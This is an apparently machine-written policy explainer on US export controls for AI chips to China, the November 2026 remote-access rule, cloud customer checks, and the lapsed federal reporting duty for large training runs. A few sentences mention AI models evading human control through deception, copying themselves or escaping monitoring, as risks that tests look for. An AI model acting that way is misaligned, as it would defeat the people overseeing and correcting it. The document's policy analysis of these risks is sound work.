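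- The chip was already on sale in the United States, and exporting it will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below half of the amount shipped to American users.
- The buyer has physical security, screens its own customers and does not give military or blacklisted users access, including over a network.
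- An independent American laboratory confirms the chip's specifications before export, by testing a sample from each batch.
- The exporter lists remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The cap on chips for China rises by one H200 for every two that go to American users, so it limits China's share of the product without setting a maximum amount of computing power. The laboratory checks whether a chip is as fast as its maker claims, but nobody tests the models the buyer later trains on it.

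Under one of the licence conditions, if the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must confirm that model weights trained on the chips will go only to parties named in the licence, unless BIS agrees otherwise. An American cloud company that buys H200s for use in the United States does not have to meet this condition.

Officials gave several reasons for the change. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the change would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but did not explain how selling chips to China would do so. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, came closer to an explanation in a BIS press statement, saying that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers in remarks quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.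 These reasons are mostly economic and don't fit well with the military reasons BIS gave in 2022 for restricting much slower chips.

### The guidance of May 31, 2026

When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers into the section that set up worldwide licensing. Once BIS stopped enforcing worldwide licensing, exporters could question whether the older requirement still applied. If it didn't, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia might be able to buy the newest Blackwell chips without a licence, even though its parent in Beijing still needed one for an older H200.

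*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), stated that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. BIS presented this as a clarification, and a spokesperson said the bureau would continue to enforce the controls rigorously. The guidance did not require "bona fide" operators of existing data centres to stop using chips they already had, but it did not define "bona fide".

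*The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites one unnamed source in the chip supply chain, who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap in about a year. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because Commerce had already told it by letter that it needed licences. The letter may not have covered server makers and resellers, so both accounts could be true. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that the guidance left a different gap open, because chip factories such as TSMC's no longer had to take special care to check whether a customer was a front for a Chinese company.

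The guidance dealt with who buys chips, so renting them from a foreign-owned data centre was possible until BIS restricted that too in November 2026.

### Licences, deliveries and smuggling

BIS normally keeps licence records confidential, but Congress can release them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), published on November 19, disclosed applications to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000, about a quarter. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals to December 2025 through May 2026. If nearly all the approved chips were H200s and MI325Xs, their combined computing power would exceed that of the largest known data centre, Amazon's site for Anthropic.

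The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Their chips make up 31 percent of the total, which led McGuire to question whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Commerce replied that its approach followed the January rule, which imposes significant security requirements. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals.

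Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. Reuters found no deliveries by May 2026, and Kessler told the committee in July that there had been "very few". The same month, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were negligible even as the number of licensed buyers grew. The first sizeable deliveries seem to have come in August, when China let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

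By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted companies to rely less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials were reportedly prepared to let in fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips.

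Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, then said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. If it covered all 600,000 chips, the average price would have been $4,000, far below any plausible price for an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or it had sold many of the chips in earlier quarters, or the stockpile estimate is too high.

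Buyers who could not get H200s turned partly to weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is many times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200s in the quarter, so chips below the export thresholds may matter more to China's supply than licensed ones.

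Evidence on smuggling is patchier. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Prosecutors have documented some cases in detail. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department disclosed a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, in which a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty.

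By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buying an H200 through an intermediary might break American rules, Chinese rules or both. Offers of servers with Blackwell chips, at more than 20 million yuan, are stronger evidence of evasion, because the January rule left chips that powerful under a presumption of denial. The high prices suggest that the controls make these chips scarce, although fast-growing demand would also raise prices.

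Members of Congress have made broader accusations. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), issued in April, the chairmen of two House committees accused China of using smuggling and remote access to get around the controls. They had just attended a classified briefing, so outsiders cannot check what they relied on. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later said that some of Nvidia's licence applications involved companies that might be fronts for smuggling. Nvidia answered that its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

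## Remote access to chips and identity checks on cloud customers

An export licence covers the movement of a chip, and until November 2026 it usually did not restrict who used the chip afterwards. A developer in Beijing could therefore rent H100s in Malaysia that it could not have bought.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export law covers goods, software and technology, but a cloud company sells a service, and its customer receives none of those things as long as nothing can be downloaded. In May 2025, BIS warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew a Chinese customer was training a model for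 military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but ordinary commercial rental remained legal.

The Singapore-based company Megaspeed shows why remote access was hard to police. It sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, as ABC News reports, and that business was largely lawful. Investigators suspect that some of its chips also went to China, which would have been illegal. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. An inspector could have ruled out smuggling by finding every chip in its rack, but still wouldn't have known who was using the chips. A bill to extend export law to remote access had passed the House by November 2026.

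### The know-your-customer proposal of January 2024

A *know-your-customer rule* requires cloud providers to verify who rents their computers. The government first planned one in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them, destroyed the evidence and moved to another provider. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers.

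President Biden's October 2023 order on AI also called for cloud providers to tell the government when a foreign person rented computing power to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce combined this reporting requirement with the identity checks in a proposed rule published on January 29, 2024.

The proposal would have required providers to establish whether each customer was foreign and, for foreign customers, to collect a name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. Providers would also have had to identify the account's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. They could have chosen their own verification methods but would have had to put them in writing and certify them to Commerce every year. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would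 have had to run equivalent checks. Commerce could also have prohibited or restricted accounts held by a particular foreign person or by customers in a particular country.

The reporting duty went further and covered what the customer was doing. A provider would have had to report a covered training run within 15 days of learning of it. The report would have had to identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices, including how it protected the model weights. Commerce left the technical definition of a covered model to later notices. The 2023 order had set a provisional one, which required more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster.

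The proposal would have applied to a London start-up as much as to a Shanghai laboratory. If an American company had rented the same cluster for the same run, the provider would not have had to report it or verify the company's identity beyond establishing that it was American. The reason was mainly legal, because both parts of the proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires a foreign interest. The Biden administration planned to learn about American runs from the developers, through the separate reporting duty under the Defense Production Act.

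Commerce took comments until April 29, 2024, and had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still finish the rule on identity checks, but there is no sign that it has.

The United States has written customer checks into its chip export controls, as in the conditions for sales to China published in the Federal Register in January 2026. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s must therefore screen its customers under American rules, while an American cloud company with many more chips has no comparable duty for the chips it runs in the United States.

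### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the exporter knows the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by declining to ask.

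Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. A cluster of 760 H200s would need more than four years at peak speed to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so the threshold is far below what frontier developers use. It is low enough to cover a cluster like the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported training its V3 model of December 2024. Together, those chips have nearly three times the threshold TPP.

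The threshold counts capacity at any one time, regardless of how long a customer rents it. A Chinese company could therefore use 700 H200s for years without triggering it. It could also rent 700 from each of several unconnected operators, which would be little use for one big training run but quite useful for serving finished models to the public. The rule does add together "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share work and data as a single system. It is less clear whether an operator must add up all its Chinese customers. Wiley Rein's summary refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's refers to "companies" and lists the method of aggregation among the main issues for public comment.

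The rule is hard to avoid after a chip has left the factory. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule counts even a small share of American content in a foreign-made product, which export law usually disregards. It also keeps the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so it covers those that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

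Officials will judge applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. Access used exclusively for commercial recommender systems needs no licence, although EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) notes that it carries a reporting requirement. That exemption could be hard to enforce, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. An operator has to know what a customer is running to tell whether the customer qualifies.

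#### Five countries and an American exclusion

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

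Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, do not need this licence if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep sending chips to its own data centre in Malaysia. The exclusion covers only the five-country requirement, so the company would still need a licence if it planned to serve a Chinese customer above the 12 million threshold from that data centre.

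#### Chips made to order

A Chinese company that cannot rent or buy an Nvidia chip might design its own and pay a foreign chip factory, or foundry, to make it. BIS addressed this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule required foundries and the companies that package and test chips to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise.

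*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean electronics newspaper, describes three ways to overcome the presumption. The first was for the chip's designer to have US government approval or authorisation. In the other two, either the foundry or an approved packaging company verified that the finished chip had fewer than a set number of transistors. The default limit was 30 billion, while an H100 has 80 billion. Smaller design companies without approval mostly relied on verification.

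Under the November rule, companies based in or ultimately owned from China and the other countries on the export rules' D:1, D:4 and D:5 lists can use only the approved-or-authorised-designer route. The same limit applies to the five newly restricted countries. The rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a shell company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to pass the transistor test. It also affects genuine Malaysian and Singaporean designers, and the Korean companies that make and package their chips. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung.

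#### Dates and loose ends

Most of the rule took effect immediately. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to the covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is limited to future exports, presumably because BIS has little control over chips it allowed to leave years ago. A separate clause gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old terms. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

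Operators may also have to worry about earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those projects. If BIS now considers some of them unlawful, it will have to explain how that fits with its 2009 and 2014 opinions.

BIS did not write the rule itself. Its press statement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. That same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Commerce for acting late on Megaspeed. China's commerce ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures the day after the announcement.

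### One training run and three customers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 B200s, which takes about seven weeks at 40 percent of peak speed. A Malaysian company will buy the chips for a new data centre near Singapore and rent them all to the developer. The chips' combined TPP is 1.8 billion, 150 times the threshold.

If the customer is Chinese, the exporter needs a licence both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because of who will use them. If the chips had already arrived for another customer, the data centre's owner would need a licence before giving the Chinese customer access. Renting through a Malaysian subsidiary makes no difference, because the rule is based on the customer's ultimate parent company. The Chinese company doesn't apply for a licence, but its run depends on whether the US government grants one.

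If the customer is Malaysian, the exporter still needs the licence for Malaysia and must check that no Chinese owner is behind the deal. Officials might attach conditions to that licence. But the rule does not apply its test of significant computing power to a Malaysian company, or require anyone to report the size or purpose of the company's training run.

If the customer is American, the need for a licence depends on who receives the chips. If the American company owns the data centre, the exporter needs no licence and only has to report the shipment. If the company rents from the Malaysian owner, the shipment probably still needs a licence, because the exclusion applies to American consignees and end users, and a remote tenant may not count as either. The rule does not cover the training run in either case.

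If the run takes place in Texas, the November rule seems not to apply even when the tenant is Chinese, because a chip that an American cloud company buys and installs there never leaves the country. Blacklists and the restrictions on military uses still matter, but for an ordinary Chinese company the 2009 reasoning still appears to hold. The 2024 proposal would have required the cloud provider to report the run.

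| Customer | Renting from an American provider under the 2024 proposal | Malaysian data centre since November 2026 | Texas data centre since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Identity check and report on the run | Licence for the destination and for the customer | No licence or federal report under these rules |
| Malaysian | Identity check and report on the run | Licence for the destination | No licence or federal report under these rules |
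| American | No report | No licence if an American company receives the chips; exporter reports the shipment | No licence or federal report under these rules |

### Checking only foreign customers

For supporters of the November rule, a distinction by nationality is the whole purpose. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". On this view, letting China rent what it cannot buy makes little sense, and an American customer poses no such problem. (BIS's approvals of H200 sales to China fit badly with that view.)

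There is also a practical argument for checking only foreign customers. If an American company misuses a rented cluster, investigators can get a warrant, question its staff and prosecute them. They can do very little to a company in Beijing after the fact, so it makes sense to check it before it gets access. Checking everyone would also burden many Americans who rent a server to run a website, and would give the government more information about them than it needs.

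The case against a foreign-only rule is that the safety reasons for checking customers apply whatever a developer's nationality. Under such a rule, a cloud provider has no duty to tell anyone about an American customer's training run, however dangerous the model. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer checks for compute providers, partly to close gaps in the export controls but also to give the government a view of frontier AI development in general. A foreign-only rule helps close those gaps but mostly gives up the broader view.

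Such a rule may not serve even the first aim well. A foreign buyer can use an American front company, much as chip smugglers have used American intermediaries. A provider that accepts a customer's word that it is American may never investigate further.

The objections about privacy and cost are convincing for small accounts but weak for large ones. Renting 50,000 B200s for seven weeks would probably cost more than $100 million, and few customers rent on that scale. The provider already knows who they are because it has negotiated contracts with them and billed them. Having to report them, whatever their nationality, would add little work.

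Such reports would still miss most domestic misuse. Someone who uses a finished model to plan a cyberattack needs only an ordinary account and far less computing power than any training threshold. Officials would learn from a report on a large training run which company was training a powerful model and roughly when it would finish, but they would have to ask the developer about the model's dangers.

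## Training-run reporting under the Biden administration, compared with the chip bans

In October 2023, two weeks after tightening the chip controls, the Biden administration placed its first binding duty on American AI developers. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to make companies report on their largest training runs and computing clusters. Companies still needed no permission to train a model, whereas exporting even one Nvidia A100 to Shanghai at the time required a licence that officials would normally refuse.

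### What the order required

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing these abilities.

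A company can't be sure whether an unfinished model will fit that description. The order therefore set numerical thresholds, to apply until Commerce wrote its own:

- more than 10^26 operations to train a model
- more than 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA
- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second

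The order does not explain why the biological threshold is a thousand times lower. Presumably the drafters thought a specialised model could be dangerous at a size where a chatbot would be harmless.

Developers had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to say who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and digital security protected them. They also had to submit the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and explain what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Cluster owners had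 to report only the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster.

Section 4.2 did not require a company to run any of these tests, so a careless developer might have had very little to disclose compared with one that tested thoroughly and had to report awkward results.

The section also did not specify what would happen if a report was alarming. It relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which let officials collect information but not stop a training run. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later described how the government might use such information, its main example was deciding whether to invest in the defence industry to counteract the danger.

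### The survey and the proposed quarterly rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The duty therefore operated in practice for just under a year before President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The survey was conducted once, but in September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a quarterly reporting requirement. A company would have emailed BIS on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 if it had crossed a threshold or planned to do so within six months. BIS would have replied with detailed questions, giving the company 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. After its last reportable activity, it would have had to confirm for seven consecutive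 quarters that it had nothing new to report.

This timetable could have let a company release a model before reporting the training run to BIS. If a company had decided in late April to start a run, trained the model in May and released it in June, its April notice would not have covered the run. BIS would have learned of it by July 15 and might have received the safety results in mid-August, two months after the model's release. Most companies would have had to give earlier notice, because they plan runs this large well ahead to secure chips and electricity.

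The proposal covered American citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under American law and individuals located in the United States. It included the foreign branches of American companies, so moving a run to Malaysia would not have avoided the reporting requirement. A company formed in China that rented a cluster in Texas was not clearly covered. The administration meant to learn about such runs from cloud providers, under its separate customer-identification proposal.

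BIS also raised the cluster threshold's connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded some older clusters, and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey. It added a fourth subject to its questions, other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. The proposal attributes this subject to the executive order, but section 4.2 of the order lists only the other three.

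BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies split that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. BIS took comments until October 11, 2024, and never issued a final rule.

### How many chips it takes

The number of chips in a 10^20 cluster depends on whether a company counts their 8-bit speed or their slower 16-bit speed, which neither the order nor the proposal specified. Using Nvidia's rated speeds without sparsity, a company would reach the threshold with approximately these numbers of chips:

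| Chip | Counting 16-bit speed | Counting 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| H100 | 101,000 | 51,000 |
| B200 | 44,000 | 22,000 |

At peak speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold takes a million seconds to complete 10^26 operations:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

At a more realistic 40 percent of peak, it takes 29 days. The two thresholds therefore roughly matched, since a cluster just large enough to require reporting could train a model that met the model threshold in about a month.

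A developer could have had to report a training run even if the owner of the cluster did not have to report the cluster. For example, 30,000 H100s fell below the cluster threshold, but running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed they could complete a 10^26-operation run in about 14 weeks. Much smaller organisations could reach the biological threshold. A hundred H100s could complete 10^23 operations in about a month, for around $174,000 at a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour.

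In the units of the export rules, the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second is a TPP of 800 million at 8 bits, slightly more than the AI Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for an entire country such as India or Poland. Under the same administration, an American company could have put that much computing power in a single data centre and would only have had to report it.

### The two policies side by side

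| | Reporting duty, October 2023 to January 2025 | Chip controls on China, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory survey; a quarterly rule that BIS proposed but never finished | Binding licence rules |
| Who is covered | American developers and cluster owners above the thresholds, at most about 15 companies | Anyone in the world who ships chips subject to US export law |
| What is forbidden | Refusing to answer; no limit on training | Shipping without a licence, which officials presumed they would refuse |
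| Maximum penalty | $10,000 fine and a year in prison for wilful refusal | $1 million fine per violation and 20 years in prison; large civil penalties |
| Enforcement staff | The BIS office that runs industrial surveys; no routine inspections in the proposal | BIS criminal investigators and a few export control officers abroad |

The gap between the two policies' penalties was smaller than it appears. A company that lied in its answers, rather than refusing to answer, could have faced prosecution under the general law against false statements to the government, which carries up to five years in prison. Still, the reporting scheme included no power comparable to barring a company from exporting.

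The difference in staff is easier to defend. A handful of officials could keep track of 15 large American companies already known to them. Export investigators had to follow chips through resellers and shell companies in dozens of countries, and even they were short-staffed. In 2024 BIS reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. A small office could probably have administered the reporting requirement as written. But the requirement gave the office only information, and the office had no routine way to check whether a developer's account of its own security was accurate.

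The chip controls did not depend on a buyer's safety practices. Officials applied a presumption of denial to Chinese buyers, even those with excellent safeguards.

### The administration's reasons and its critics

The Biden administration treated the two policies as responses to different problems. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. That goal was a reason not to slow developers down at home. According to the opening of the 2023 executive order, the speed of AI progress compels the country to lead, and promoting innovation and competition is one of the order's eight principles.

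The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also justified quarterly reports mostly on grounds of national strength. BIS argued that weapons makers, intelligence equipment manufacturers and cybersecurity firms would need advanced models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable and whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them. The government might also need to "stimulate development". Only the last argument concerned the danger that foreign adversaries or terrorists would use the models.

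BIS had to justify the rule under a defence-supply law, so the reasons it gave may not have been its only ones. A question about whether a model can copy itself makes more sense as a safety question than as a check on military supplies. In January 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told the Associated Press that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before companies released them to the public. Officials could learn from the survey that a system was unsafe, but they would have needed a new law to keep it off the market. When President Biden signed the order, he said Congress still needed to act.

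Critics who thought the duty went too far attacked both its threshold and its legal basis. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. Omaar wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, had made a fuller case that summer. She argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number would catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

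The time needed for reporting was a weaker complaint, at 333 hours a year for companies that spend billions. Critics had a stronger case against the open-ended questions, since the proposal allowed BIS to go beyond its listed subjects and a later administration might have used that freedom for purposes unrelated to safety. Collecting the reports also created a security risk, because a description of how every leading developer protects its weights would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

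Other critics thought the government was asking for too little. In September 2023, before the order, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed that an independent body license developers of the most powerful models. The order was very mild by comparison. BIS wrote that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so when the rule was proposed, the government might have had no finished model to ask about. Supporters could answer that the rule was for the next generation of models, and that officials who had never regulated AI needed to learn about the industry first. That was a reasonable defence of a high threshold in 2024, as long as the government would lower it if models stopped getting bigger.

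### What a restored threshold would miss

The largest training runs kept growing, but many advanced models stayed below the reporting threshold. The clearest evidence so far is Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Before then, outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Leading developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. A regulator that relied on outside estimates could easily misjudge which companies owed it a report.

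The result does not seem to depend on leaving out later stages of training. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN cites a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. This stage can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, that had almost identical errors in predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

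For models near the reporting threshold, it matters how a rule counts the stages of training. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations in the first stage and 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, or 1.2 × 10^26 in total. The developer would have had to report under the 2023 order, which counted all the operations used to train the model. The 2024 proposal counted those in a "training run", and although it defined training to include the later stages, a company could have argued that it had completed two separate runs. California's 2025 law removes this ambiguity by adding the stages together, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

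A 10^26-operation threshold restored today would miss most of the 2026 Claude models, though probably not the strongest. A commenter in the backslashN thread guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fell below the threshold and that the more powerful Mythos and Fable models might well be above it. Anthropic has not confirmed this. The commenter also argued that the threshold would cover fewer models as training methods improve. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and better methods have since cut the requirement to a third, a developer could now train an equally capable model right at the threshold. Another improvement would bring such a model below it.

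The cluster threshold, by contrast, would cover many more sites now than it did in 2024 if the reporting duty were restored. The leading data centres of mid-2024 were roughly at the threshold, and the largest now has about seven times their computing power. However, the duty would fall mainly on the cloud companies that own the sites, and their reports would give the location and size of each cluster but not the models trained there.

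Restoring the 2024 proposal in full might cover some of the missing models. Once a company had crossed either threshold, BIS could have asked about its dual-use foundation models, which the proposal defined by their capabilities, with no minimum number of operations. A developer with one very large run might have had to answer questions about its smaller models too. However, the proposal's introduction says the requirements were intended for models that met the technical conditions, which suggests a narrower reading. On either reading, a developer that rented all its chips and kept every run below 10^26 operations would have owed no report.

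Lowering the threshold is the simplest fix. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, and that the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation somewhat more credible, although a lower threshold would also put duties on smaller rivals. At 10^25, a month of training on about 10,000 H100s would trigger a report. Many more companies would have to report, some of them with unremarkable models, and better algorithms would eventually let developers train capable models below the new threshold too.

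Kaplan would rely less on any single measure. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic proposes to combine testing a finished model's abilities, testing whether it can escape monitoring, and assessing how much AI contributes to building its successors, with independent evaluators working inside the companies. Those measures track danger more closely than a count of operations does. But most of them require an existing model, and the 2023 duty was meant to notify the government while a developer was still planning the run. A low compute threshold could still provide that early notice if it only required the company to identify itself, with any heavier duties depending on the test results.

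## The 2025 reversal: the end of federal reporting and the AI Action Plan

President Trump ended the federal reporting duty on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He left every chip export control in place that day, including the week-old AI Diffusion Rule. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls, more sales of American AI to partner countries, and less regulation of developers at home.

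### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda, many of them on immigration, climate or the pandemic. In its opening section he attacked diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but gave no reason for ending the order on AI.

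Revoking an executive order withdraws a president's instructions to agencies, but that alone does not cancel the rules agencies have made. Trump therefore told the directors of two White House councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents and take steps to rescind, replace or amend it. They had little to rescind on AI reporting, because BIS had sent out only one survey and never finished its quarterly reporting rule. BIS still had the legal power to collect reports, though it was no longer under instruction to do so.

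The White House told Congress in March 2025 that the revocation did not affect the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which President Obama had declared in 2015. Trump's 2021 order on identity checks for foreign cloud customers rests on that emergency.

On January 23 Trump signed a second order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He had already ended the reporting duty three days earlier, though this order is sometimes credited with ending it because its opening section mentions revoking existing AI policies. The order required the president's advisers for science, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security to review every action agencies had taken under the revoked order and identify any that might obstruct American "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as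 far as the law allowed. If a formal repeal would take time, the agencies had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The same advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

BIS's proposed reporting rule fell within this review but remained a pending project for months. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows it still listed among rules at the final stage that September. The listing is weak evidence that BIS meant to issue the rule, because agencies often carry old projects over from one agenda to the next. BIS also does not seem to have announced a formal withdrawal. The delay did not hurt developers, because a proposed rule is not binding. A later administration could still use the draft and the 2024 comments as a starting point.

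### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

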